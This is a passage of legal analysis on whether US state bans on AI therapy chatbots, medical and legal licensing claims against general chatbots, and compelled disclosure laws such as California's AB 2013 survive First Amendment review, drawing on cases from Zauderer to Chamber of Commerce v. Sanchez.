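|---|---|---|
| Nevada | No chatbots built to deliver mental health care, and no claims that AI can deliver it | Signed 5 June 2025 |
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | In force 1 August 2025 |
| Vermont | AI may not deliver mental health services independently | In force 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI may not advertise or represent itself as a qualified mental health professional | In force 1 July 2026 |
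| Maine | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice | In force 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots | In force 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Tennessee's law does not really belong on the list because, as summarised, it forbids a false claim. A chatbot that did not make that claim could still discuss a user's depression.

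The bans have already changed what people in some states can use. The company that makes Ash, which it markets as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois within two weeks of the state's ban (Rinehart, 2025, *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*). The company would be a natural challenger to the law because it sells what the law forbids.

### Who may practise, or what the conversation is about

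Illinois would describe its Act as a rule about who may practise. *Chiles* treated setting qualifications as the traditional role of licensing, and the Act does not require licensed therapists to hold particular opinions. A licensed human could say anything that Ash might say to a user.

A challenger would argue that the same Act bans conversations based on their subject. A chatbot may talk to an Illinois user about football or her tax return, but must stop when the conversation becomes treatment for her depression. An official would have to read the transcript to know whether the company had broken the law, just as officials in *Reed* had to read a sign to know which rules applied to it.

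The best guide to this disagreement is a ruling on human doctors, *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners*. Judge Hardiman (2026) wrote the opinion for the Third Circuit on 31 August, five months after *Chiles*. Two specialists licensed in other states wanted to advise patients in New Jersey by video. They argued that New Jersey violated their right to speak by requiring them to get a New Jersey licence first.

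Hardiman agreed with much of their argument. He wrote that diagnosis and advice are speech, and that a law requiring a licence to give them regulates speech. The burden was not incidental, since the doctors might never physically treat the patient in New Jersey. The law was also content-based, because it required a licence to convey a particular message, namely a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. By contrast, the Second Circuit had found New York's licensing law for mental health counsellors content-neutral in 2023. That law applied to speech with a therapeutic purpose, whether counsellor and client discussed anxiety or favourite films.

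New Jersey still won, because Hardiman concluded that the long tradition of licensing doctors ruled out strict scrutiny. Henry VIII let the Royal College of Physicians license London doctors in 1518. English physicians then mostly observed and prescribed and left manual work to others, so licensing them meant regulating speech. American states later repealed most of their early licensing laws, but by 1898 all of them required a licence again. Hardiman did not choose between the two less demanding tests, because the law passed the stricter of them, intermediate scrutiny.

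Under this approach, the Illinois Act may escape strict scrutiny if it belongs to the licensing tradition, even though it restricts conversations because of their content. Illinois can argue that it does belong, because the Act takes no side between schools of therapy. But the tradition Hardiman traced concerns medicine, and states began to license counsellors only in the 1970s. He also declined to say exactly how much other speech the tradition covers.

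The Illinois ban is more vulnerable than New Jersey's rule because it burdens speech more. The New Jersey doctors faced fees of $550 to $700 and a wait of weeks or about three months, and Hardiman thought the extra burden was slight. Ash's maker cannot get a licence for its chatbot by paying a fee and waiting, so Illinois would have to defend a complete exclusion. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, recently ruled against Indiana in its case against the woman who advises families on home funerals.

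Not all of the state's stated reasons for the law would help defend it in court. *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement by the state's licensing department (IDFPR), says the law protects patients and "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". A court is unlikely to accept protecting jobs as a reason to stop a willing adult from reading something. On safety, the announcement cites a news report of a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. One bad answer is weak evidence for banning every product, though the state could gather more.

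A challenger would also point to Utah, which lets therapy chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data. A company there that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state gets a defence against claims of unlicensed practice. Under strict scrutiny, Illinois would have to prove that Utah's approach protects people less well. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a judge could ask why Illinois thought a total ban was necessary.

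The restrictions on licensed therapists need a separate defence. Suppose a psychologist wants her clients to use a chatbot between appointments, and reads every transcript afterwards. She is qualified, so the state cannot say that it is keeping out the unqualified. It is regulating how she practises, and *Chiles* made it less certain how far a state may do that when the practice consists of words. Illinois's best answer is that the restriction favours no viewpoint, which in Justice Kagan's view would make the question harder.

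### The exemptions in the Illinois Act

The Act exempts religious counselling if it comes from faith leaders who do not present it as clinical therapy. This exemption just leaves an older vocation alone if the Act regulates who may practise, but it causes trouble if the Act regulates the subject of a conversation. A pastor and an unlicensed counsellor might comfort a widow in much the same way, and the pastor's counselling is lawful partly because it is religious. levon003 thinks that spiritual chatbots remain legal too. If so, whether a chatbot could counsel anyone would depend on its religious message, and the rule would plainly be content-based. However, Taft's summary refers to faith leaders, and a judge who wanted to uphold the Act could read the exemption as limited to humans.

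Peer support is also exempt. The Act defines it as help from "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use, without clinical intervention. The exemption supports the state's claim that it has not banned depression as a topic. But it weakens the claim that Illinois is protecting vulnerable people from the unqualified, because a peer supporter needs no licence. The Act distinguishes an untrained peer from a chatbot by the fact that the peer is human. There may be good reasons for that distinction, since a peer knows what recovery is like and one faulty chatbot can reach thousands of people, but they are different from the reasons for requiring therapists to pass an exam.

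The last exemption covers self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. It resembles the distinction in *Lowe* between a newsletter and personal advice. An interactive app has features of both, since anyone can download it but each user gets different replies. The exemption also depends partly on what the product claims to be. levon003 raises the possibility that a developer might keep an app on sale in Illinois just by relabeling it as self-help. To that extent, the Act works like a rule against false credentials. This makes the Act easier to defend but less protective of users, who would get the same replies from the relabeled app.

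The exemptions are more consistent with a rule about who may practise than with a ban on a subject, because they leave many people in Illinois free to talk about mental illness. The state's position is harder to defend because it excludes chatbots without giving them any way to show that they are competent.

### General chatbots as unlicensed doctors

The therapy bans may not cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not sell as a therapist. Newsday reported that many of these laws leave out general chatbots. Rinehart thinks it is unclear whether the Illinois Act applies to ChatGPT, because the Act covers services that improve mental health and many people use ChatGPT for that.

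Older medical licensing laws are broad enough to raise the same question. New Jersey's covers anyone who offers "by any means or methods to diagnose, treat, operate or prescribe" for a disease or injury. A chatbot that states the daily limit for ibuprofen is repeating information found in any reference book. But if the user adds that she takes a blood thinner and has stomach pain, and the chatbot tells her which painkiller to take instead, its answer fits the statute's wording fairly well. Courts have applied such laws to unlicensed people who only talked. Hardiman cites the 1907 New York conviction of a man who gave no drugs but purported to diagnose a disease and prescribed a diet, and a 1943 ruling against a food-store owner in New Jersey who told people what was causing their ailments.

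Several injured users or their families now make this argument against OpenAI. Scott Winters, a pastor, sued in San Francisco in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) says that ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a nervous system disorder, and wrote him a personalised recovery plan. He says it also persuaded him that he did not need medical attention. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he nearly died of a blood clot in the lung, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the advice. His eight claims include the unauthorised practice of medicine and violation of California's new AI licensing rules. The court has grouped his case with other suits over ChatGPT.

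The parents of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by recommending doses. In October, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* described a suit by David Rosenthal. He says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, and that he ended up in hospital.

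The First Amendment may be less of an obstacle for these plaintiffs than for a licensing board. Winters, like a patient in the malpractice suits that *Chiles* distinguished, would have to show that the advice was bad and that it hurt him, while Pennsylvania does not have to show that Emilie hurt anyone.

The injunction Winters wants is harder to defend than his claim for damages. It would make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis and treatment, and end the conversation automatically in a health emergency. This would be a court-imposed output mandate that applied to every user, including those the answers help. A judge could compensate Winters without such an order.

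States would have some evidence if a court asked for proof of harm. ArentFox Schiff cites a randomised study from the Oxford Internet Institute with more than 1,200 participants. Those who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than people using a search engine. When the chatbots were given the full details directly, they identified the condition in 94 percent of cases. Much of the error came from users who left out symptoms and chatbots that did not ask about them. Doctors are trained to take a medical history, so the study gives some support to licensing, but it also suggests a narrower rule requiring chatbots to ask more questions before they answer.

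In another test that the firm cites, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 51.6 percent of genuine emergencies. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a model with, by its own count, 71 percent fewer factual problems in health answers. A legislature that bans medical answers because an older model performed poorly may have to defend the ban in court when a much better model is available.

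### General chatbots as unlicensed lawyers

The main case about legal advice is Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it, and she turned to ChatGPT. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had led her to file a frivolous lawsuit. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI*.

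OpenAI has asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the case, arguing that Dela Torre "was entitled to represent herself" and to use ChatGPT as a tool to do so (quoted in The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). The suit was still pending on 9 October. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, points out that Nippon relied on a nineteenth-century Illinois law that bars unlicensed persons from practising law. Nippon did not plead a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services, though that law looks like the better fit. The judge could dismiss the claim for reasons like that without ruling on the First Amendment.

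If the judge reaches the free speech question, *Upsolve* suggests that intermediate scrutiny would apply, although that decision does not bind courts in Illinois. Dela Torre is not complaining of incompetent advice, so Nippon would have to rely more on the burden that baseless filings put on courts and opponents. Judges can already penalise the person who files them, and OpenAI can argue that this protects Nippon without restricting what anyone may read about the law. The result could affect many litigants, since Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers.

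### Where the comparison with human professionals fails

Licensing is a mild restriction when a person can meet the requirements. New Jersey's doctors pass an exam, finish their training and undergo a background check, and may then say what they think. A chatbot might well pass the exam, but no state in the table has created a way for it to qualify, and a Virginia bill would have forbidden the state to license therapy bots. A licensing law applied to software is therefore close to a flat ban. Utah's filed safety policy comes closest to an alternative, and a state that offered something similar would have a stronger case in court.

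A professional also has a relationship with the client. A therapist must keep confidences and is personally liable for careless treatment. A chatbot's developer stores the conversation under its own terms, and because of this difference Colorado barred chatbots from implying that health privacy law protects what users tell them. The absence of these duties is a good practical reason to regulate chatbots, but it weakens the legal argument for treating them like professionals. White's test in *Lowe* and Justice Jackson's dissent in *Chiles* both depend on a personal relationship with a client or patient, and nobody at OpenAI had taken personal charge of Winters's health.

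Licensing laws are also written as if each occupation had its own practitioners, but a user who has lost her job might ask one chatbot about her lease, savings, blood pressure and despair. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* lists therapy, tax, legal and financial help among the services people now get from AI. A human who did all this would need several licences, and the developer would need them in every state where it has users. Each board's rule might look modest by itself, but if every board enforced its rule against general chatbots, the user could get facts about her problems and no advice on what to do.

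Hardiman thought medical licensing did little damage to free speech, partly because unlicensed people can still join the public debate about medicine by writing books and giving lectures, even if they cannot advise individual patients. This argument is weaker for a chatbot, which speaks to one person at a time and adapts its answer to what that person has said.

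## Compelled commercial disclosure: what a company can be made to say

A state can require a company to disclose information to its customers or the public instead of deciding who may give advice. Courts often accept these requirements more readily than bans when the company is selling something. Their reasoning comes from a case about an Ohio lawyer's newspaper advertisement.

### The lawyer's advertisement

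In 1982 Philip Zauderer advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device withdrawn from the market in 1974. The advertisement included a drawing of the device and the promise, "If there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." More than 200 people responded, and Zauderer filed lawsuits for 106 women.

Ohio reprimanded Zauderer, partly because his advertisement used a drawing and offered legal advice, which the state's rules for lawyers' advertisements forbade. It also objected that the advertisement did not tell clients that if they lost, they might still owe the costs of the lawsuit, even though they would owe him no fee.

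In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld only part of the reprimand. Ohio could not punish Zauderer for the legal advice in his ad. It also could not punish him for the drawing, which was accurate, because protecting the dignity of the legal profession did not justify banning illustrations. But it could require him to mention litigation costs. Justice White, writing for the Court, reasoned that commercial speech is protected mainly because consumers value the information, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving out a particular fact.

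For disclosures of this kind, White required only a reasonable relationship to the state's interest in preventing deception. Ohio did not need a survey to show that people confuse fees with costs, because the risk was obvious. White described the required statement as "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which Zauderer offered his services. He added that an unjustified or unduly burdensome requirement could still violate the First Amendment by discouraging people from advertising. Courts have since treated most of those words as separate conditions.

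### Factual and uncontroversial

A literally accurate statement can still fail the requirement that it be purely factual. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the National Association of Wheat Growers and other farm groups challenged a cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals on a state list of carcinogens. The state listed glyphosate because a World Health Organization agency had classified it as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency and most other regulators that studied it disagreed.

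The usual warning was that a chemical is "known to the State of California to cause cancer". This was true of glyphosate in the sense that it was on the state's list, but shoppers would probably think scientists had established the danger. California proposed a longer warning with both the agency's finding and the contrary ones. The Ninth Circuit rejected that too, by two votes to one, because the warning as a whole still implied that glyphosate was unsafe. The court applied intermediate scrutiny instead of Zauderer review, and the warning failed that test.

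This makes it hard for a state to warn people before scientists agree, when a label that fairly reports the disagreement may be the most accurate one available. The result is easier to defend for glyphosate, where one agency was nearly alone in its view, than for a risk that divided experts evenly.

"Uncontroversial" might mean that nobody disputes whether a statement is true, or that its subject is not controversial. Stenz (2019) writes in *The Demise of Zauderer* that other courts had considered only whether the information was true. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court considered the subject. Nobody disputed that California offered the low-cost services described in the licensed clinics' notice, but those services included abortion, which Justice Thomas called anything but an uncontroversial topic.

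Read broadly, that sentence would remove *Zauderer* review from any disclosure about a politically sensitive subject. The Ninth Circuit read it more narrowly in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019). Berkeley required shops to tell customers that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow, and to refer them to the phone's manual. After *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court sent the case back to be reconsidered, and the Ninth Circuit again refused to block the requirement.

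The majority thought each sentence was true, and that a true statement does not become controversial merely because someone can connect it to a controversial issue. *NIFLA* was different because the clinics had to promote the very thing they existed to oppose, whereas phone shops took no side in a comparable moral dispute. Judge Michelle Friedland, dissenting in part, said that customers would take the notice to mean that carrying a phone in a pocket was dangerous, which Berkeley had not tried to prove. Her method of reading a notice as a whole is close to the one the same court later used for glyphosate. The two decisions are easiest to reconcile by the federal position, since federal rules supported Berkeley's statement about exposure limits but federal regulators disagreed with California about glyphosate. (A trial judge later held that federal law overrode Berkeley's ordinance, a ground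 that had nothing to do with free speech.)

### About the company's own service

Another reason the Court refused to apply the lenient test in *NIFLA* was that the licensed clinics had to advertise services the state provided, while Zauderer had to state a term of his own offer. A state would likewise have trouble using *Zauderer* to make a chatbot company promote a public health clinic, even if every word about the clinic were true.

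Courts have applied the test to more than prices and other contractual terms. Berkeley's notice, for example, was about using a phone safely. But the connection to a sale is weaker when a disclosure does not accompany a product. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit considered a federal rule that made some companies report, to regulators and on their websites, whether their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The phrase referred to minerals whose sale might finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court held that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and point-of-sale labels, so it did not cover these reports.

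The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025) made a similar argument against California's climate laws, that the emissions reports did not concern a product or service on offer. This point matters for AI too, because a notice on a chatbot's screen is much more like the advertisement in *Zauderer* than a report filed with a state agency is.

### Not unduly burdensome

A true and relevant disclosure can still take up too much space. San Francisco required certain advertisements for sugary drinks to warn that these drinks contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. The warning had to fill at least 20 percent of the advertisement, inside a border. In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), all 11 judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the trial judge should have blocked the rule.

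The majority applied *Zauderer* and relied on the city's own evidence, which indicated that a warning half the size would work. It did not decide whether the wording was factual. Two other judges thought the wording was inaccurate because it did not distinguish type 2 diabetes from type 1, which sugary drinks do not cause. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen would not have applied *Zauderer*, because the advertisements were not misleading.

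*NIFLA* is a second example. The notice that unlicensed centres were not medical facilities was plainly factual, but the Court struck it down because California had shown only a hypothetical risk that women would be confused. The notice could also overwhelm the centre's message. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement, in as many as 13 languages in some places.

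These cases make *Zauderer* review stricter in practice than rational-basis review, because *NIFLA* requires a disclosure to address a problem that is more than hypothetical. *American Beverage* also requires a government to consider whether a smaller notice would do, although under *Zauderer* the availability of another method was not enough to invalidate a disclosure rule.

### Purposes other than preventing deception

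Zauderer's advertisement was misleading because it left out a fact. Many disclosure laws are instead meant to improve health or help people choose between products, and some judges think these laws should face a stricter test.

The D.C. Circuit's *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014) is the leading decision for the broader view. Congress required shops to show where meat came from. A 2009 rule let a label read "Product of the United States and Canada". Canada and Mexico successfully challenged it at the World Trade Organization, partly because the labels were imprecise. The government then required more detail, such as "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". Meat companies objected that the new rule also ended a cheap way to label meat from animals of different origins that were processed together.

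The full court upheld the rule. It accepted that *Zauderer* referred to preventing deception, but said the reasoning applied more widely, because a seller's interest in withholding a fact is just as small when the government requires disclosure for some other reason. The First and Second Circuits had already reached the same conclusion, and the Ninth Circuit later joined them.

The government still needed an adequate reason, and the D.C. Circuit found several. Congress had required origin labels on various goods since 1890. In one survey, 71 to 73 percent of consumers said they would pay for origin information about food, though the judges noted that respondents could say this without spending anything. Labels could also limit the damage from a contaminated food by letting shoppers avoid one country's products instead of the whole category. The court found that these reasons together made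 the government's interest substantial, so it did not decide whether a weaker interest would be enough.

Tushnet (2014) noted in *COOL story, part 1* that the judges disagreed deeply. Brett Kavanaugh, then on the court, agreed with the result but wrote that government cannot rely only on an interest in informing consumers, since every disclosure law would serve that interest. He relied instead on the long history of origin labels and their support for American farmers. A state that requires AI disclosures has no comparable history to cite, so under Kavanaugh's approach it would do better to identify a specific harm.

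The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In 2010 it applied *Zauderer* to advertisements by debt relief firms, but those advertisements could mislead in much the same way as Zauderer's. Justice Thomas said in that case that he was willing to reconsider *Zauderer*. Eight years later, in *NIFLA*, he wrote that the Court was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible" or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. That sentence protects familiar warnings, but the Court did not specify how old a warning must be.

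### Two rulings on cigarette packets

A 2009 federal law requires pictures and written health warnings on the top half of the front and back of cigarette packets. Tobacco companies have challenged two sets of pictures, and two appeals courts reached opposite results.

The first set of picture warnings for cigarettes, from 2011, included a man smoking through a hole in his throat and a corpse with a stitched chest. Each warning also gave a phone number for help quitting. In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. FDA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck the pictures down, 2 to 1. The court thought that *Zauderer* applied only to disclosures that address deception, and that the pictures tried to arouse emotion and frighten people into quitting rather than state facts. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to show that the warnings would directly reduce smoking.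 The agency's own estimate was that they would lower the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The FDA tried again in 2020 with 11 realistic illustrations of particular conditions, including one of a woman with a large growth on her neck beside a warning about head and neck cancer. It left out the telephone line and changed its stated purpose from reducing smoking to improving public understanding of the risks.

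In March 2024, the Fifth Circuit upheld these warnings under *Zauderer*. It reasoned that a picture can be factual, and that a true statement remains factual even if it upsets people. It treated a statement as uncontroversial if nobody disputes its truth in good faith and it is not central to a live political or moral argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal that November. Two months later, a trial judge postponed the rule on grounds unrelated to free speech, finding that the FDA had probably exceeded its powers under the 2009 law.

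The pictures differed, which explains part of the disagreement, but the choice of test probably mattered more. *American Meat Institute* had by then overruled the 2012 decision's view that *Zauderer* applies only to disclosures meant to prevent deception. Under *Zauderer*, the FDA could justify its warnings as a way to inform people, without proving that they reduced smoking.

That difference matters for a new technology because a legislature may know that users misunderstand a product long before it can measure whether a warning changes their behaviour. A law requiring a factual notice would then have a good chance of surviving in the Fifth Circuit, but might fail in a court that demands evidence of changed behaviour.

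### Reports on harmful content and drug prices

A disclosure that falls outside *Zauderer* usually faces intermediate scrutiny, as the glyphosate warning did, if it is commercial speech, and strict scrutiny if it is not. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and several other western states, has recently decided four cases on where that boundary lies.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law on the design of online services that children are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a company had to assess in writing whether its design might expose children to harmful material, and write a plan to reduce the risk. California could demand the assessments but would keep them confidential. The court held that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. It made companies give opinions about harmful speech, including other people's speech, and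 those opinions were not part of any commercial transaction. The court also thought California was using the companies as censors, because a company that labelled material harmful then had to plan how to keep children from it.

Three weeks later, the same court decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Another California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and on how many posts they had flagged in each category. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that these reports were not commercial speech. A company can describe its terms of service without taking a view on what counts as disinformation, but the law made it explain its policies in categories the state had chosen. California settled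 the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

Even a count of flagged posts can contain an opinion, because counting disinformation requires deciding what is false. A company that doesn't use that category must either create one or report that it has none. In *Zauderer & Compelled Editorial Transparency* (2023), the law professor Eric Goldman argued that reports on moderation are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and usually do not concern the terms of an offer.

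Other courts have been more receptive. In 2022 the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits applied *Zauderer* to Texas and Florida rules that required platforms to explain why they removed posts, though the Eleventh Circuit still found Florida's version too burdensome. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court sent both cases back and, citing *Zauderer*, told the lower courts to consider whether the required explanations unduly burdened expression. That brief instruction gives states some reason to argue that *Zauderer*'s lenient test can apply even to an expressive business.

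In 2025 the Ninth Circuit was also more sympathetic to the state in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Oregon required drug makers to report information about expensive new drugs and large price increases, including costs and the factors behind an increase. The trial court ruled for the drug makers' trade group, but the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that economic information about particular drugs on sale was commercial speech even though the reports did not propose a sale. The law passed intermediate scrutiny, so the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

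Oregon's reports were also politically sensitive, since drug prices are a frequent election issue, but they were about what each company charged for its own product. A drug maker could report its costs without agreeing that its prices were too high.

### Climate reports in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*

The fourth case combined facts and opinions in a single challenge to two California laws. Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) covers companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, in three categories:

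- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its own vehicles.
- Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers and customers.

Senate Bill 261 (SB 261) requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change and how they are responding. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates that SB 253 reaches about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

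The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, and Judge Otis Wright refused a preliminary injunction in August 2025. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's January 9 2026 hearing on SB 261*, he treated SB 253 as a factual disclosure under *Zauderer* and applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force, without giving reasons (*United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph*).

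A three-judge panel decided the appeal on 9 November 2026, the day before the first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due. Judge Nguyen, who had objected to extending *Zauderer* in the soda case, wrote the majority opinion and again avoided relying on it. The majority held that the reports are commercial speech and that requiring them likely passes intermediate scrutiny, so it did not decide whether *Zauderer*'s easier test applied.

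WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes the court's reasons. The emissions reports contain facts about a company's own operations, which investors can use to judge its financial prospects. Nguyen compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may indicate a greater risk of poor returns. No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

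The majority accepted two of the three purposes California offered, to give investors accurate data and to reduce emissions. It credited studies that found emissions reductions of about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting. It rejected the third purpose, to prevent misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the state had not shown that companies talking about climate change routinely mislead people. California had cited companies that promoted themselves as green while lobbying against climate laws, but the court did not consider this inherently misleading.

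The majority concluded that Scope 3 reports were not commercial speech, because they describe the conduct of many third parties and have too little connection to the reporting company's own operations and dealings with investors. It therefore applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers and customers or estimate them from industry averages, and the majority doubted that either method was accurate enough to justify the burden. It also found no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

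The business groups argued that California could estimate emissions itself, and the choice of test affected how the court treated this alternative. The court rejected the argument against Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports under intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, however, state estimates were among the less burdensome options that counted against Scope 3 reports, according to Morrison Foerster.

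All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional. The law would require a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to say how climate change should influence its strategy. The majority, as quoted by WilmerHale, called the required content "subjective ideological assessments". The court thought California could instead encourage voluntary reports or regulate emissions directly.

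Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). The requirement that companies report their own emissions therefore survived by one vote.

The ruling is preliminary. The trial court must still decide the merits and whether SB 253 can operate without its Scope 3 requirement. If it cannot, the reporting requirements that the Ninth Circuit allowed could be struck down too. A petition asking a larger panel to rehear the case was generally due around 23 November. In mid-November, the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed no such petition.

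### Facts about a company and judgements on a contested subject

Taken together, the Ninth Circuit's decisions favour disclosures of what a company has done over disclosures of what it thinks about a public controversy. The distinction is sensible because a company can state its fuel use without giving an opinion on climate policy, but has to give one to explain how climate change should affect its business.

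But the boundary is less clear than the results in *Sanchez* suggest. Scope 2 emissions usually come from someone else's power station, yet the majority treated them as part of the buyer's operations, presumably because the buyer chooses how much electricity to use. A company also chooses its suppliers, so the difference between Scope 2 and Scope 3 is partly one of degree. Accuracy may better explain the different results, since a company can read its electricity bill but often has to guess what its suppliers' suppliers emit.

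Federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business, which involves judgement about the future. Reading *Sanchez* to condemn every compelled prediction would threaten those rules. On a narrower and more plausible reading, SB 261 failed because it required predictions and value judgements about a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state. Judges would still have to decide which subjects are contested, and a subject that seems technical when a legislature passes a law may be a campaign issue by the time a court reviews it.

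A state worried about chatbots' answers on ibuprofen could require a developer to report how often, in its own tests last year, its chatbot stated a dose above the limit on the packet. That resembles a Scope 1 report, because the developer would be counting past results from its own product against a standard that few people dispute. If the state instead asked how many users had taken too much after reading an answer, the developer would have to investigate or estimate what other people did, as with Scope 3. If the state required the developer to explain how society should balance access to medical information against the danger of overdoses, the requirement would be closest to SB 261, and the developer would have a strong argument for strict scrutiny.

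## Disclosure about training data and risk

The Ninth Circuit is considering how its compelled disclosure cases apply to an AI developer. xAI, the maker of Grok, has challenged a California law that requires it to publish a summary of the data it used to train its models. The law does not dictate Grok's responses, but the reasoning in the case could affect whether courts uphold other laws in California and New York that require developers to disclose safety risks.

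### What AB 2013 requires

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who make a generative AI system available to Californians, even free of charge. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a law professors' blog, quotes the 12 topics that the summary must cover. They include:

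- the sources or owners of the datasets
- roughly how many data points they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose

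PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) lists three exemptions from the California law, for systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and systems built for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. The law applies retroactively to models released since 2022.

AB 2013 does not require developers to reveal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture or the full contents of its datasets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from her drawings might find the name of a dataset to check, but no searchable list of works. The law also has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general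 would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, it says, reveals no trade secrets. It argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. It challenged the law only as applied to itself.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles and Riverside refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He agreed that xAI could sue, because it did not want to disclose more and California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it.

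On the First Amendment claim, Bernal first considered who would receive the information. *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug price case, indicates that a law that makes a company speak directly to the public generally gets strict scrutiny, unless the speech is commercial. AB 2013 is such a law because developers must post the summary themselves instead of filing it with an agency.

xAI had also argued that the three exemptions made the law content-based. LawAI, the research institute where Sokhansanj and Arnold work, thinks this argument is weak because the exemptions depend on what a system is for. xAI hardly needs it, since a duty to state particular facts already dictates content.

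Bernal then concluded that the summaries are probably commercial speech. Courts often ask whether speech is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive, but Bernal treated these factors only as a guide because they were developed for advertisements that companies chose to publish. He relied instead on *Stolfi*'s broader idea that speech can be commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. For example, someone with medical questions might want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data.

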